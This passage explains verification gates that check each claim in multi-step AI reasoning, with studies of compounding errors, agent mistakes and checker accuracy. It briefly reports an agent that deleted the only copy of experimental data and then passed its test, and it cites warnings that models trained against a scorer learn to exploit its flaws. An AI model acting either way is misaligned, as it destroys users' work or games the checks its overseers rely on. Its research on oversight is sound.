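# Verifying intermediate claims before AI reasoning builds on them

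## What a verification gate is

A verification gate is a check that keeps a statement from being used in later reasoning until a person, another model or an ordinary program has accepted it. Gates matter most in long tasks, where each conclusion may be used to reach later ones. An AI research assistant, for example, uses notes from its earlier searches to plan new ones and finally writes a report, while a coding agent builds each change on the one before. An early mistake in such a task can spoil much later work that is otherwise sound.

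Suppose a city asks an AI system whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones. The system works in three *rounds*, or cycles of reasoning, each passing its output to the next. In round one, it reads the manufacturer's documents and notes that the battery lasts 15 years, but the documents give 15 years for the bus and 8 for the battery. In round two, it calculates that an electric bus costs $300,000 more than a diesel one and saves $25,000 a year, for a net saving of $75,000 over 15 years. In round three, it recommends the purchase without rechecking the battery life. The arithmetic is right, but each bus will need a second battery at $120,000, which turns the saving into a loss of $45,000.

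The 15-year figure for the battery is a *claim*, a single statement that someone could judge right or wrong. Once round two relies on it, it is also a *premise*. The $75,000 gain is a *propagated error*. It follows validly from a wrong premise, so it has no support, but a reader who checks only the sums will find no mistake. A *gate* at the end of round one would have sent the battery claim to a *checker*, the person, model or program that accepts or rejects it. A checker can make a *false acceptance*, such as passing the 15-year figure, or a *false rejection*, such as refusing the correct figure of 8.

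Research agents already in use work in much the same loop. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) audited six of them, five proprietary and one open-source, on 100 queries chosen for being troublesome. It found that 10 to 15 percent of the agents' claims had no support in the evidence they had gathered. The paper classifies later actions that build on such content as "propagation hallucination". These made up under 2 percent of planned actions in the five systems the audit could score, but that count leaves out conclusions in the final report.

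*Chain reliability* is the probability that every claim in a chain is correct. If pᵢ is the probability that claim i is correct given that all the earlier ones are, then

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

and the words "given that" spare us any assumption that errors are independent. Three rounds at 90 percent each give 73 percent. (How fast real chains decay is a matter for experiment.) Now put a gate after each round. Let a be the chance that the checker passes a wrong claim and r the chance that it refuses a correct one. The share of accepted claims that are wrong, the *accepted-claim error rate*, is

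(1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + p(1 − r)].

With p = 0.9, a = 0.2 and r = 0.05, this comes to 2.3 percent, and the chance that the three-round chain is correct rises to 93 percent if the system redoes each refused claim with the same odds as before. The gate sends back one claim in eight for rework, and more than a third of those are correct.

Verification gates can reject correct steps in practice. *Checking reasoning steps*, a tutorial from Ought, a research organization that worked on reasoning with language models, uses a four-step solution to a word problem about cookies. A model estimates the probability that each step is correct, assuming the previous ones are. The estimates are 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83, which multiply to 0.18 for the whole solution. All four steps are correct, but a gate that required at least 0.6 for each step would have rejected the second and third.

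### Gates and other kinds of checking

A check is a gate only if the system must act on its verdict. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) sets out four conditions for agents. The verdict must come from a component separate from the one that did the work. A controller must enforce the verdict, so that the agent cannot treat it as advice. Each check must cover one level of the task (a step, the assembled parts, or the final answer), so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. Retries must be limited, and when they run out, the system must decline to answer and name the level that failed. In the full design, only accepted results enter the memory that later steps read.

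Afoud and Wu built part of their design around a small model in a pilot. The two versions without checks answered none of ten questions, running until they hit a step or token limit, while a version with checks and no planning stage answered eight of ten and declined the rest. The evidence is thin, at 47 runs on five test items, and the pilot could not separate the effect of the checks from that of the extra loop controls in the same versions. Afoud and Wu use "gate" only for checks by fixed program logic and call a checking model a "judge"; other designers use "gate" for both.

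The memory rule is the central part of a verification gate, and *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it exactly. Let P be the facts given in a problem and K the set of conclusions accepted so far. A new step may draw only on P, K and background assumptions that it states openly, such as that a father is a parent. A model translates the step into formal logic, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows. If the step scores high enough, its conclusion joins K. If not, the reasoning model rewrites the step using a note on what failed. Steps that the solver cannot decide get partial credit, so an accepted conclusion has not necessarily been proved. Gates can also test more than validity. *STAR-PólyaMath* (2026), a system for mathematics, requires each step to pass both a logic gate, which checks whether the reasoning is correct, and a goal gate, which checks whether the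 step delivered what the plan asked of it.

Checking only the final answer takes less work, but it misses many wrong steps. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and graded the individual steps. Of the 388 solutions with a right answer, 194 contained at least one wrong step. Among the solutions with a wrong answer, about half of all steps were correct. A final check would therefore accept the wrong steps in the first group and discard the correct steps in the second. A wrong step may not matter in a textbook exercise if the answer is right, but it can cause errors when someone reuses the intermediate result. Hu and colleagues also point out that a user may have acted on a finished response by the time a check finds a flaw in it. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547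 papers on long-running agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find that single pass/fail checks become uninformative as tasks lengthen, and that researchers respond by creating step-level signals.

Many of those signals are used to train a model rather than to gate its reasoning. A scorer grades each step and the grades become rewards, so the model learns better habits. This can work. Xie and colleagues' training method produced a right answer with no wrong step in 46.7 percent of attempts at a 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 34.5 percent for an earlier method that gave one score to the whole response. But when the trained model is in use, nothing stops it from building on the wrong steps it still makes. *VeriGate* (2026) also warns that a model trained against a scorer can learn to exploit the scorer's flaws without reasoning any better. A gate that allows endless retries risks a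 milder form of this problem.

### Four gates in an engineering system

Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, describes a system that turns a photograph of a metal part into an engineering report. In the demonstration nine agents, all running on one language model under different instructions, divided the work. The first estimated the part's shape and material from the photograph. Another built a mesh, the division of the part into small elements on which a stress calculation runs. Others chose loads, ran the calculation, assessed the results and wrote them up, while an orchestrator decided which agent ran next. The system has four gates:

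1. A reviewing agent compares the mesh with the original photograph. It counts holes and other features for itself instead of accepting the mesh builder's count, checks that the mesh is continuous where features join, and traces the outline for steps and gaps.
2. A convergence check reruns the critical load case on a coarser mesh. If peak stress or deflection changes by more than a set tolerance, the result owes too much to the mesh, and the gate rejects it.
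3. A bounds check requires the computed stresses and deflections to fall between upper and lower limits from textbook formulas.
4. A code check tests each way the part could fail, such as yielding or bending too far, against the relevant clause of a design standard.

Each gate returns 0 (reject), ½ (pass with a warning) or 1 (pass). If a gate rejects the work, the orchestrator adds corrective instructions to the agents' shared record and reruns the responsible agent, or an earlier one if the fault arose there. For example, a rejected mesh goes back to the mesh builder with the reviewer's objections. After five attempts at one gate, the system calls a person. The limit of five is a setting that Wilke does not derive. The system does not rerun an agent for a warning, but records it for the supervising engineer to resolve before signing off.

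Wilke tried the system once, on a steel shelf bracket. The run took 22 minutes and cost about a dollar. No gate sent anything back, so the return path and the limit of five remain untested. The second and third gates passed their material with warnings. The fourth returned "fail", which Wilke counts as a correct outcome because the bracket was too weak for the assumed load of 200 newtons. The fourth is a gate in a looser sense than the others because it judges the bracket more than the reasoning about it.

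A wrong premise passed all four gates. The first agent put the bracket's arm at 125 mm and its thickness at 2.5 mm. Wilke later measured 150 mm and 3.0 mm, so both figures were 17 percent too low. No gate was dedicated to checking these measurements. The mesh reviewer looks at features and joints and has only the same photograph. The third gate's formulas take the same 2.5 mm as input, so the limits shift with the error. The verdict on the bracket was still right, partly by luck. With the true dimensions, the textbook formula gives a bending stress of 400 megapascals instead of 480, still far above the 133 allowed, and in the deflection formula the two errors cancel. A bracket nearer its limit could have got the wrong verdict. Wilke concedes that the gates themselves rely on language models and also need checking, and insists that a professional engineer sign off on every analysis.

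### Where the idea comes from

The problem is older than AI. In lectures of 1952, which appeared in print in 1956, von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail. One of his examples is a memory cell that repeats a single bit to itself and errs with probability ε at each cycle. If ρₛ is the probability that the bit is still right after s cycles, then

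ρₛ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)ˢ (ρ₀ − ½),

which shrinks towards zero. In the long run the cell's content is a coin toss. Long chains of parts go the same way, he argued, unless some control mechanism stops the errors from accumulating.

Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority. If each copy errs independently with probability η, and the part that takes the vote fails with probability ε, the result errs with probability at most ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³). When this is repeated, the error settles at roughly ε + 3ε², as long as ε is small. If ε is one sixth or more, the error drifts to one half whatever the designer does. A rigorous version for arbitrary networks needed parts that fail less than 0.73 percent of the time and roughly tripled the size of the machine with each added layer, which von Neumann called impractical. He then carried each signal on a large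 bundle of lines and put "restoring organs" between the parts that compute. These do no calculation and only restore a degraded signal towards a clean yes or no. A gate does the same job between rounds of reasoning. The analogy is limited, because a restoring organ compares copies that ought to agree and that fail independently, whereas a claim in a research report often exists in one copy, and two language models may well make the same mistake.

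In AI, work on checking reasoning steps began with the question of what to reward. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning steps, using grade-school mathematics. The two gave similar rates of wrong answers. But what the study calls trace error, the share of right answers whose reasoning contains a wrong step, was at best 12.4 percent for models trained directly against final answers and 3.8 percent for the best method with step-level feedback. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) scaled up the step-level approach, with 800,000 human labels on steps from 75,000 solutions to harder problems. In both studies, people looked for the first mistake in a solution and were not asked to judge the later steps separately.

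Neither group built a gate. Lightman and colleagues multiplied a scoring model's step probabilities together and used the product to rank finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues came closer in one training method, which generated 96 candidates for each step and continued from the highest-scoring one. That method continued even when all 96 were wrong, whereas a gate can reject them all. The group also tried choosing step by step when the model was in use, which added one or two points of final-answer error compared with choosing among whole solutions.

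### Why overseers want gates

The case for using gates for oversight comes mostly from Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), which argues for supervising how a system works rather than how its results turn out. *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea through Holden Karnofsky's writing to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Ought gives two reasons for supervising the process. First, nobody can observe the outcomes of many long tasks, such as a thirty-year forecast, in time to use them as feedback. Second, when an outcome can be measured, a capable system has an incentive to game the measure.

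The remaining option is to judge the steps. Ought's example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. Few readers could tell whether the finished review is right, but many could tell whether a given study was a randomized trial, or whether its participants resembled the person asking. If the long task can be broken into short ones that each make sense alone, people can supervise work that none of them could assess as a whole. The approach depends on this breakdown, which Ought calls the fundamental problem to solve. Ought also concedes that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results had already displaced more structured ones because they performed better.

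The shelf bracket example still shows why a verification gate is appealing. No reviewer would want to redo by hand a stress calculation on 171,504 mesh points seven times. The thickness of the steel is a single claim that anyone with the bracket and calipers could have settled in a minute.

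## Finding out whether errors compound

A gate takes time and sends back some correct work, so a designer needs to know how much harm errors do without one. The simplest model gives every one of the N claims in a chain the same probability p of being right. Chain reliability then becomes:

R = pᴺ

Take 20 dependent claims, each right 95 percent of the time. On average only one of the 20 is wrong, which sounds tolerable. But 0.95²⁰ is 0.36, so only 36 percent of such chains are free of error. Solving the formula for N gives the length at which chain reliability drops to a chosen level s:

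N = ln s / ln p

| Chance that each claim is right | Chain reliability over 20 claims | Claims needed to bring reliability below half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 7 |
| 95% | 36% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 693 |

When p is close to 1, the length of chain that a system can complete half the time (s = ½) is about 0.69 / (1 − p). Halving the error rate therefore doubles this length.

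The model assumes that errors are independent, so an error doesn't change the odds for the next claim. It also assumes that difficulty is constant, so claim 20 is no harder than claim 1, and that mistakes are never repaired, so one wrong claim makes the final answer wrong. Repairing a mistake raises the chance that the final answer is right, which is usually what the user cares about. It doesn't raise chain reliability, because the chain still contained a wrong claim.

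### LeCun's argument and the replies

In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, applied the same arithmetic to language models in general, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and reads its own output before writing the next. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that later tokens can't bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a different design.

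Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, grant these assumptions for the sake of argument and draw the opposite lesson. An improvement from 99 to 99.5 percent accuracy per step would barely show on a test of short questions, yet it doubles the length of task a model can finish. When they wrote, the length of software tasks that models could complete was doubling every seven months. Under the formula, that required only that the error rate per step halve every seven months. Their argument doesn't refute LeCun's exponential, because a long enough chain still fails at any fixed error rate, but they deny that the exponential sets a ceiling on the length of tasks models can complete.

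A different reply is that errors can shrink as they travel. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, treat an error as a quantity with a size. In a simplified version of their analysis, each step adds a fresh error of at most ε and multiplies the error it inherits by a factor J:

new error ≤ J × old error + ε

If J is one half, the error never exceeds 2ε, however long the chain, but if J is 1.5, it can pass 6,000ε by step 20. The full version sums these products over every path by which an early error can reach the last step.

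Li and colleagues prove that small transformers trained to imitate gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate step by step, converge to a solution where errors shrink. This is plausible because each step of gradient descent pulls the estimate back towards the target. But when they fine-tuned a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to run graph algorithms, its loss rose steeply over six steps. Their formula gives a worst case, which was about eight times the measured gap for that model and at least 100,000 times the gap for two others. The analysis also suits numbers better than facts, because a slightly wrong estimate can improve in later steps, but a report that names the wrong country has no error that can shrink gradually.

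A simpler objection to LeCun's assumption that a model cannot recover from an error is that the model can notice a mistake and correct it in the next sentence.

### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues tested the independence assumption with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied all the knowledge and the whole plan. All but the two smallest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. The models could look up words or add pairs of numbers almost flawlessly over many turns, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

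Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. A turn counts as right if the model adds the correct number to its own previous total, even when that total is wrong, so the fall means the models were making new mistakes more often, not just carrying old ones forward. The cause was either the growing length of the conversation or the models' own earlier mistakes in it.

To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's past answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters almost overcame the problem of length but remained vulnerable to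 errors in their own history.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering. At turn 100, they did as well after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. The researchers suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern in its context. The system also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model may approach each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. A research agent is less able to ignore its earlier findings, because it cannot rederive all of them in every round.

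Telling models to check the previous total before adding to it helped much less. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns and then ran out of space for the conversation. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, which is a reason to delete a rejected claim from the text a model reads rather than just mark it as wrong.

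The task is artificial, but the researchers also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that 20, 33 and 48 percent of the failures on the three benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, but warned that judging whether a step is correct in such tasks is subjective. Thinking models could also complete many steps before their first error. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, added 2,176 numbers in a single turn with a success rate of at least 80 percent. If the chance of getting N steps right is pᴺ, that is about one error in 10,000 steps.

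A model that reasons at length can still have trouble recovering from an early mistake. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied two small reasoning models on competition mathematics. The researchers cut the reasoning off after its first stretch, made the model answer immediately, and used that answer to label the stretch right or wrong. When the first stretch was wrong, accuracy after the full reasoning was 40 percent lower on average. The gap appeared on both easy and hard questions, so difficulty alone does not explain it.

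They then planted errors. They took the summary of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the answer, changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared, and had the model continue from there. One model finished correctly 94.8 percent of the time with the unaltered text and 28.5 percent with the altered text. The other model's rate fell from 71.4 to 37.0 percent. This is a harsh test, because the planted text was a nearly complete solution and gave the model little reason to start again. Even so, both models recovered in more than a quarter of cases, which would be impossible under the simple model of compounding errors.

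### Mistakes in 2,518 agent runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence on agents, with 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 involved using a computer through a terminal, 565 involved repairing software and 102 involved analysing biological data. The agents used Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models. Terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps, and the longest had 200.

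Each step consists of a thought, an action and the environment's response. The researchers labelled a step as a mistake only if the agent made a decision that changed something (reading a file didn't count), the decision was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently marked the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. The two agreed substantially, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also checked labels for every step against the datasets the runs came from.

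After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of runs. In 38.5 percent, they never acknowledged the mistake, based on a language model's reading of their later reasoning. Agents that did notice had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues call the recovery and detection figures directional because they come from smaller samples.

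The overall recovery rate was 30.5 percent, but it differed widely between software and terminal agents. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 percent of cases and still solved the task about three quarters of the time, because a failing test exposed the error and a passing test confirmed the repair. Terminal agents usually noticed the mistake but recovered less than a fifth of the time. Within each group, noticing made almost no difference. Software agents recovered 76 percent of the time whether or not they noticed, and the corresponding rates for terminal agents were 18 and 16 percent. Recovery seems to depend on feedback that can confirm a repair. The overall rate therefore reflects the mix of tasks as much as the agents, and should not be applied to a different mix.

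Mistakes also clustered. In software runs, the error rate was 3.0 percent after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one, a 13.7-fold increase. In terminal runs, the rates were 5.3 and 58.1 percent, a 10.9-fold increase. Part of the increase may be due to hard tasks, which cause both the first wrong step and the next. The figures also combine new mistakes with inherited ones, which Sinha and colleagues' measure separates. A language model classified 58 percent of mistakes as new in the first third of a run and 39 percent in the last third.

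When errors cluster, the p in pᴺ should be the accuracy after correct steps rather than the average accuracy. A chain stays free of errors only if each correct step is followed by another correct one, so if the two software rates held at every step, a 20-step chain would have a reliability of 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent. In the long run, 4.8 percent of steps would be wrong, close to the 5 percent in the 20-claim example, and using that average would put reliability at only 37 percent. Clustering leaves fewer chains with errors than the average rate would predict, but those chains contain more wrong steps.

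The chain model leaves out recovery from mistakes and gradual failure. In 343 runs, about 30 percent of those solved, the agent made a mistake but still completed the task. In another 588 runs, 43 percent of the failures, the annotators found no single step at which the run went wrong. These runs deteriorated through several weak decisions, so a gate that checks for a single false claim might have passed every step.

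Failure was also hard to detect from the last step, which was itself labeled correct in about 84 percent of failed software and terminal runs. Some solved runs had also done permanent damage. In one example, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of the data from a long-running experiment and then passed its test.

### Six judges and a small trained checker

Rahman and colleagues used these runs to build TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs and 44,341 steps. A model reads a finished run and must name the step with the first mistake, or report that there is none. They tested six large models as judges. The last two columns below give approximate rates of false acceptance and false rejection, calculated from the published precision and recall by treating each software run as a single claim.

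| Judge | First mistake found, software | First mistake found, terminal | First mistake found, science | Failed software runs accepted | Correct software runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8% | 29.9% | 57.9% | 29% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.1% | 32.2% | 50.0% | 38% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.2% | 24.6% | 39.5% | 68% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.9% | 32.3% | 63.2% | 18% | 55% |
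| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.9% | 27.7% | 36.8% | 34% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 19.1% | 22.7% | 52.6% | 26% | 54% |

No judge found the exact step of the first mistake in even a third of the software or terminal runs. The best judge reached 63.2 percent on the science runs, which were much shorter. Judges were often close. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake in 48.7 percent of software runs.

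The researchers say the judges did better on the easier question of whether a run failed at all. Their scores are F1, which combines the share of flagged runs that actually failed with the share of failures caught. As a baseline, a judge that flagged every run would score 68 on software and 86 on terminal tasks, because so many of the benchmark's runs failed. The best real scores were 70 and 88, and five of the six judges scored below the baseline on software.

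These results probably understate what a gate can achieve today. None of the six judges is from the newest generation of models, and a gate checks one step at a time instead of searching a long transcript for the first mistake. However, a gate checks each step before its consequences appear, and those consequences sometimes reveal a mistake.

Rahman and colleagues also trained their own checker, Scout, which has only 4 billion parameters. They first had Gemini 3 Flash write explanations for the human labels and kept only those whose verdicts matched the labels exactly. They trained Scout on 1,904 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning. Most steps are correct, and a checker that approves everything would score 50 percent if the reward averaged the share of correct steps it approves and the share of wrong steps it catches. The researchers multiplied the two shares instead, so that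 approving everything earns no reward for the steps of a failed run. A smaller part of the reward was for a correct verdict on the whole run.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout locates first mistakes better than the large judges, even in the science runs, though it had no training in science. They also used it to pick the best of several attempts at a task. Success rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent on Terminal-Bench, from 75.6 to 78.0 percent on a set of software repairs and from 50.1 to 53.2 percent in biology. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same attempts, success was 84.3 percent on Terminal-Bench and 75.8 percent on the software repairs. Scout's largest gain, on Terminal-Bench, is seven or eight tasks out of 89, in the field that supplied most of its training data. These tests used finished attempts, so they don't show how well gating works. Rahman and colleagues propose stopping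 an agent at its first mistake while it works, but they did not test this.

### Measuring compounding in one's own system

These results vary so much with the task that a designer should measure compounding directly. One method is to run each step twice, once with correct earlier answers and once with the system's own earlier answers. The error rate with correct answers shows how hard the step is, and the increase with the system's own answers comes from earlier mistakes.

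Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Omanic* with 967 four-step questions. One asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968, where that number is how many three-person committees seven people can form. The answers to the four steps are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael. When models answered without writing out their reasoning, they got the last step wrong 33.0 percent of the time after their own earlier answers, 4.7 points more than after correct ones.

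Even with perfect premises, the models failed at step four about 28 percent of the time, far more often than at earlier steps, so most of the errors there did not come from compounding. The steps were not equally difficult, and someone who saw only the rising error rate could easily blame propagation. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the error rate at every step, but errors still accumulated towards the end.

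The same data allow a test of the multiplication rule. GPT-5.4's accuracies on the four steps, each given correct earlier answers, multiply to 42 percent, but it answered 49 percent of the full questions correctly. With step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 66 and 71 percent. The questions are multiple choice, so a model can guess the final answer correctly after getting an earlier step wrong. Anyone who copies the method also needs enough questions, because with 100 in each condition, the sampling error on a gap like Omanic's would be about 6.5 points, which is larger than the gap.

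A second method is to vary the length of the task and record how far the system gets before its first error. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures of 5 to 95 steps, with every step spelled out. They counted a step as correct if its value followed from the model's own earlier values, so a propagated error did not count again. For the ten models that usually showed their work, the share of steps completed before the first incorrect one fell from 88.8 percent in 5-step procedures to 28.4 percent in 95-step ones.

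That fall does not show that errors breed errors. If every step were right with probability p, the average correct prefix would be

(p + p² + … + pᴺ) / N.

A constant p of 96 percent gives 89 percent for 5 steps and 25 percent for 95, close to what Panda and colleagues measured. Pooling strong and weak models blurs the comparison, but the lesson holds for a single system too. To find out whether p changes, take the runs that are still correct before each step and count how many go wrong at that step. If the rate stays flat, pᴺ is a fair description. If it rises, later steps are harder or the growing context is doing harm. Comparing correct and self-generated premises then shows how much further harm comes from the mistakes themselves. (Planting errors deliberately can also help to decide where checks should go.)

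The definition of an error matters as much as the method. When Panda and colleagues increased the allowed deviation from 0.1 to 1 percent, the average correct prefix of one model, Magistral, rose from 51.7 to 85.1 percent, because many of its "errors" were small approximations. Answers that a program could not read are weak evidence about reasoning, yet they made up 28.8 percent of the wrong answers on the shortest procedures and 43.1 percent on the longest. For seven of the ten models, 12 to 20 percent of examples had a right answer despite a wrong intermediate step.

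The study included no commercial frontier models, and the largest open models it tested did far better than its averages suggest. On two sets of procedures that all 15 models attempted, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5 had correct prefixes above 99 percent. Any measurement of compounding goes out of date when the model changes.

### Longer tasks

The length of tasks that AI can complete has grown very quickly. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures it as a time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. The newer figure comes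 from new, harder tasks, so the two horizons do not give an exact doubling time. The old tasks had become too short, since most of those behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

A fixed error rate, as in LeCun's argument, could not produce such growth. Either steps have become more reliable, agents have become better at recovering from errors, or both. A time horizon cannot separate these causes because it is based only on whether the task succeeded.

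Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for work that other people will rely on. If failures occur at a constant rate per hour of human work, which is the same assumption as in pᴺ, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent success would have a horizon of just under nine hours at 80 percent and about 23 minutes at 99 percent.

METR's new tasks have checkable answers, and many involve software, where Rahman and colleagues found agents recovering from mistakes they had not noticed. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found that the three measures of progress that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily verify an answer. It warns that tasks without such checks may not have seen the same gain. Literature reviews and purchasing recommendations have no test suite to expose a false premise, so a 27-hour horizon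 in software may not carry over to them.

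## Splitting reasoning into claims and checking each against accepted ones

When no test suite will expose a false premise, a checker has to judge the reasoning itself. This requires splitting the reasoning into statements small enough to judge and identifying what each one depends on.

### Turning text into claims

*Given claims* are the ones a system receives as input, and *derived claims* are the ones it works out. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) limits the checker to testing whether each derived claim follows, so the given claims must be verified some other way. In the bus example, the manufacturer's documents are given. The statement that the battery lasts 15 years is derived, because the system produced it by reading those documents. If a designer labels that statement as given, the checker will not test it.

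Extracting claims from text can introduce errors. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes three tests for extracted claims. The text must support each claim, the claims must cover everything in the text that someone could check, and each claim must keep the context a checker needs. For example, if "It lasts 15 years" comes from a paragraph about a bus, a checker who sees only that sentence can't tell whether it refers to the bus or its battery. Claimify, an extraction method from the same paper, identifies sentences that remain ambiguous even in context. The source text supported 99 percent of the claims Claimify extracted. This figure measures only whether the claims match the source, which may itself be wrong.

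### How large a claim should be

Large claims can hide errors. If the evidence strongly supports two of a claim's three parts, that support can drown out a contradiction in the third, as *CREDENCE* (2026) describes. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same pattern, with multi-part statements passing on partial evidence. The usual remedy is to check the parts separately and accept the whole only if every part passes. (A majority vote among the parts would bring the problem back.)

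This strict rule causes more false rejections. If a checker refuses a correct part with probability r, and its mistakes are independent, it refuses a correct claim of k parts with probability

1 − (1 − r)ᵏ.

With r = 0.05 and four parts, that is 19 percent. But the system identifies which part failed and can redo only that part.

A claim can also be too small. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) measures a claim's size by its "atomicity", the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts it contains. A claim with one fact has atomicity 0, and a claim with four has atomicity 2. Pieces with atomicity below 0 are trivial. For example, splitting a sentence that describes *The String* as a collection of poetry yields pieces such as "String exists", which pass verification easily and carry almost no information. Such pieces also lower the measured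 error rate without correcting any errors. If one claim in ten is wrong and the system adds two trivial truths for every real claim, the share of wrong claims drops from 10 percent to 3.3 percent.

The best claim size depends on the checker. Lu and colleagues measured a checker's confidence as the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, confidence was highest on single facts for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and on four-fact claims for a smaller model trained for fact-checking. They then trained a policy to decide whether to split a claim further, using the change in the checker's confidence as the reward. On multi-fact claims written by Perplexity's AI, the policy raised accuracy by an average of 12 points. But on four-fact claims written by ChatGPT and checked against retrieved evidence, accuracy was 65 percent with the policy and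 81 to 89 percent with fixed ways of splitting. Because confidence can rise while accuracy falls, a designer should choose a claim size using examples with known answers.

Splitting does not always help. In *MiniCheck* (2024), dividing claims into two to four facts each barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on specialised checkers and multiplied the cost by two to four. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting made checks of numerical claims less accurate, mainly because some sub-questions were about side issues and misled the model.

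Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had annotators mark the sentences of evidence relevant to each part. Splitting helped when the checker saw each part with its own evidence, but it did not help, and often did harm, when every part came with the full body of evidence. Wrongly labelling a part "unverified" did less damage to the verdict on the whole claim than a confident wrong answer.

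These studies checked facts against documents. In a chain of reasoning, the evidence for a claim is mostly other claims, so matching evidence to each claim means finding its premises.

### Three faults in one algebra problem

You and colleagues illustrate how derived claims fail with a school problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? If x is the numerator, then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, so 5x = 6x − 14 and x = 14. A faulty solution goes as follows:

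- **x/(3x − 7) = 3/5.** This claim misstates its source, because the problem says 2/5.
- **5x = 9x − 20.** This is an invalid inference. Multiplying out the previous line gives 9x − 21.
- **x = 5.** This is a propagated error. It follows correctly from 5x = 9x − 20, which is wrong.

A checker can catch the 3/5 by rereading the problem. It can catch the 20 without seeing the problem, by redoing the multiplication. To catch the propagated error, it needs the information that the previous line failed.

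### The premise graph

A *premise graph* records which claims each claim depends on. Each claim is a point, and an arrow runs from each premise to the claim that uses it. No claim may support itself, even indirectly, so the arrows never form a loop. The bus example makes a graph of eight claims:

| | Claim | Rests on | Loses support if this claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The battery lasts 15 years | Documents | 6, 7, 8 |
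| 2 | The bus lasts 15 years | Documents | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
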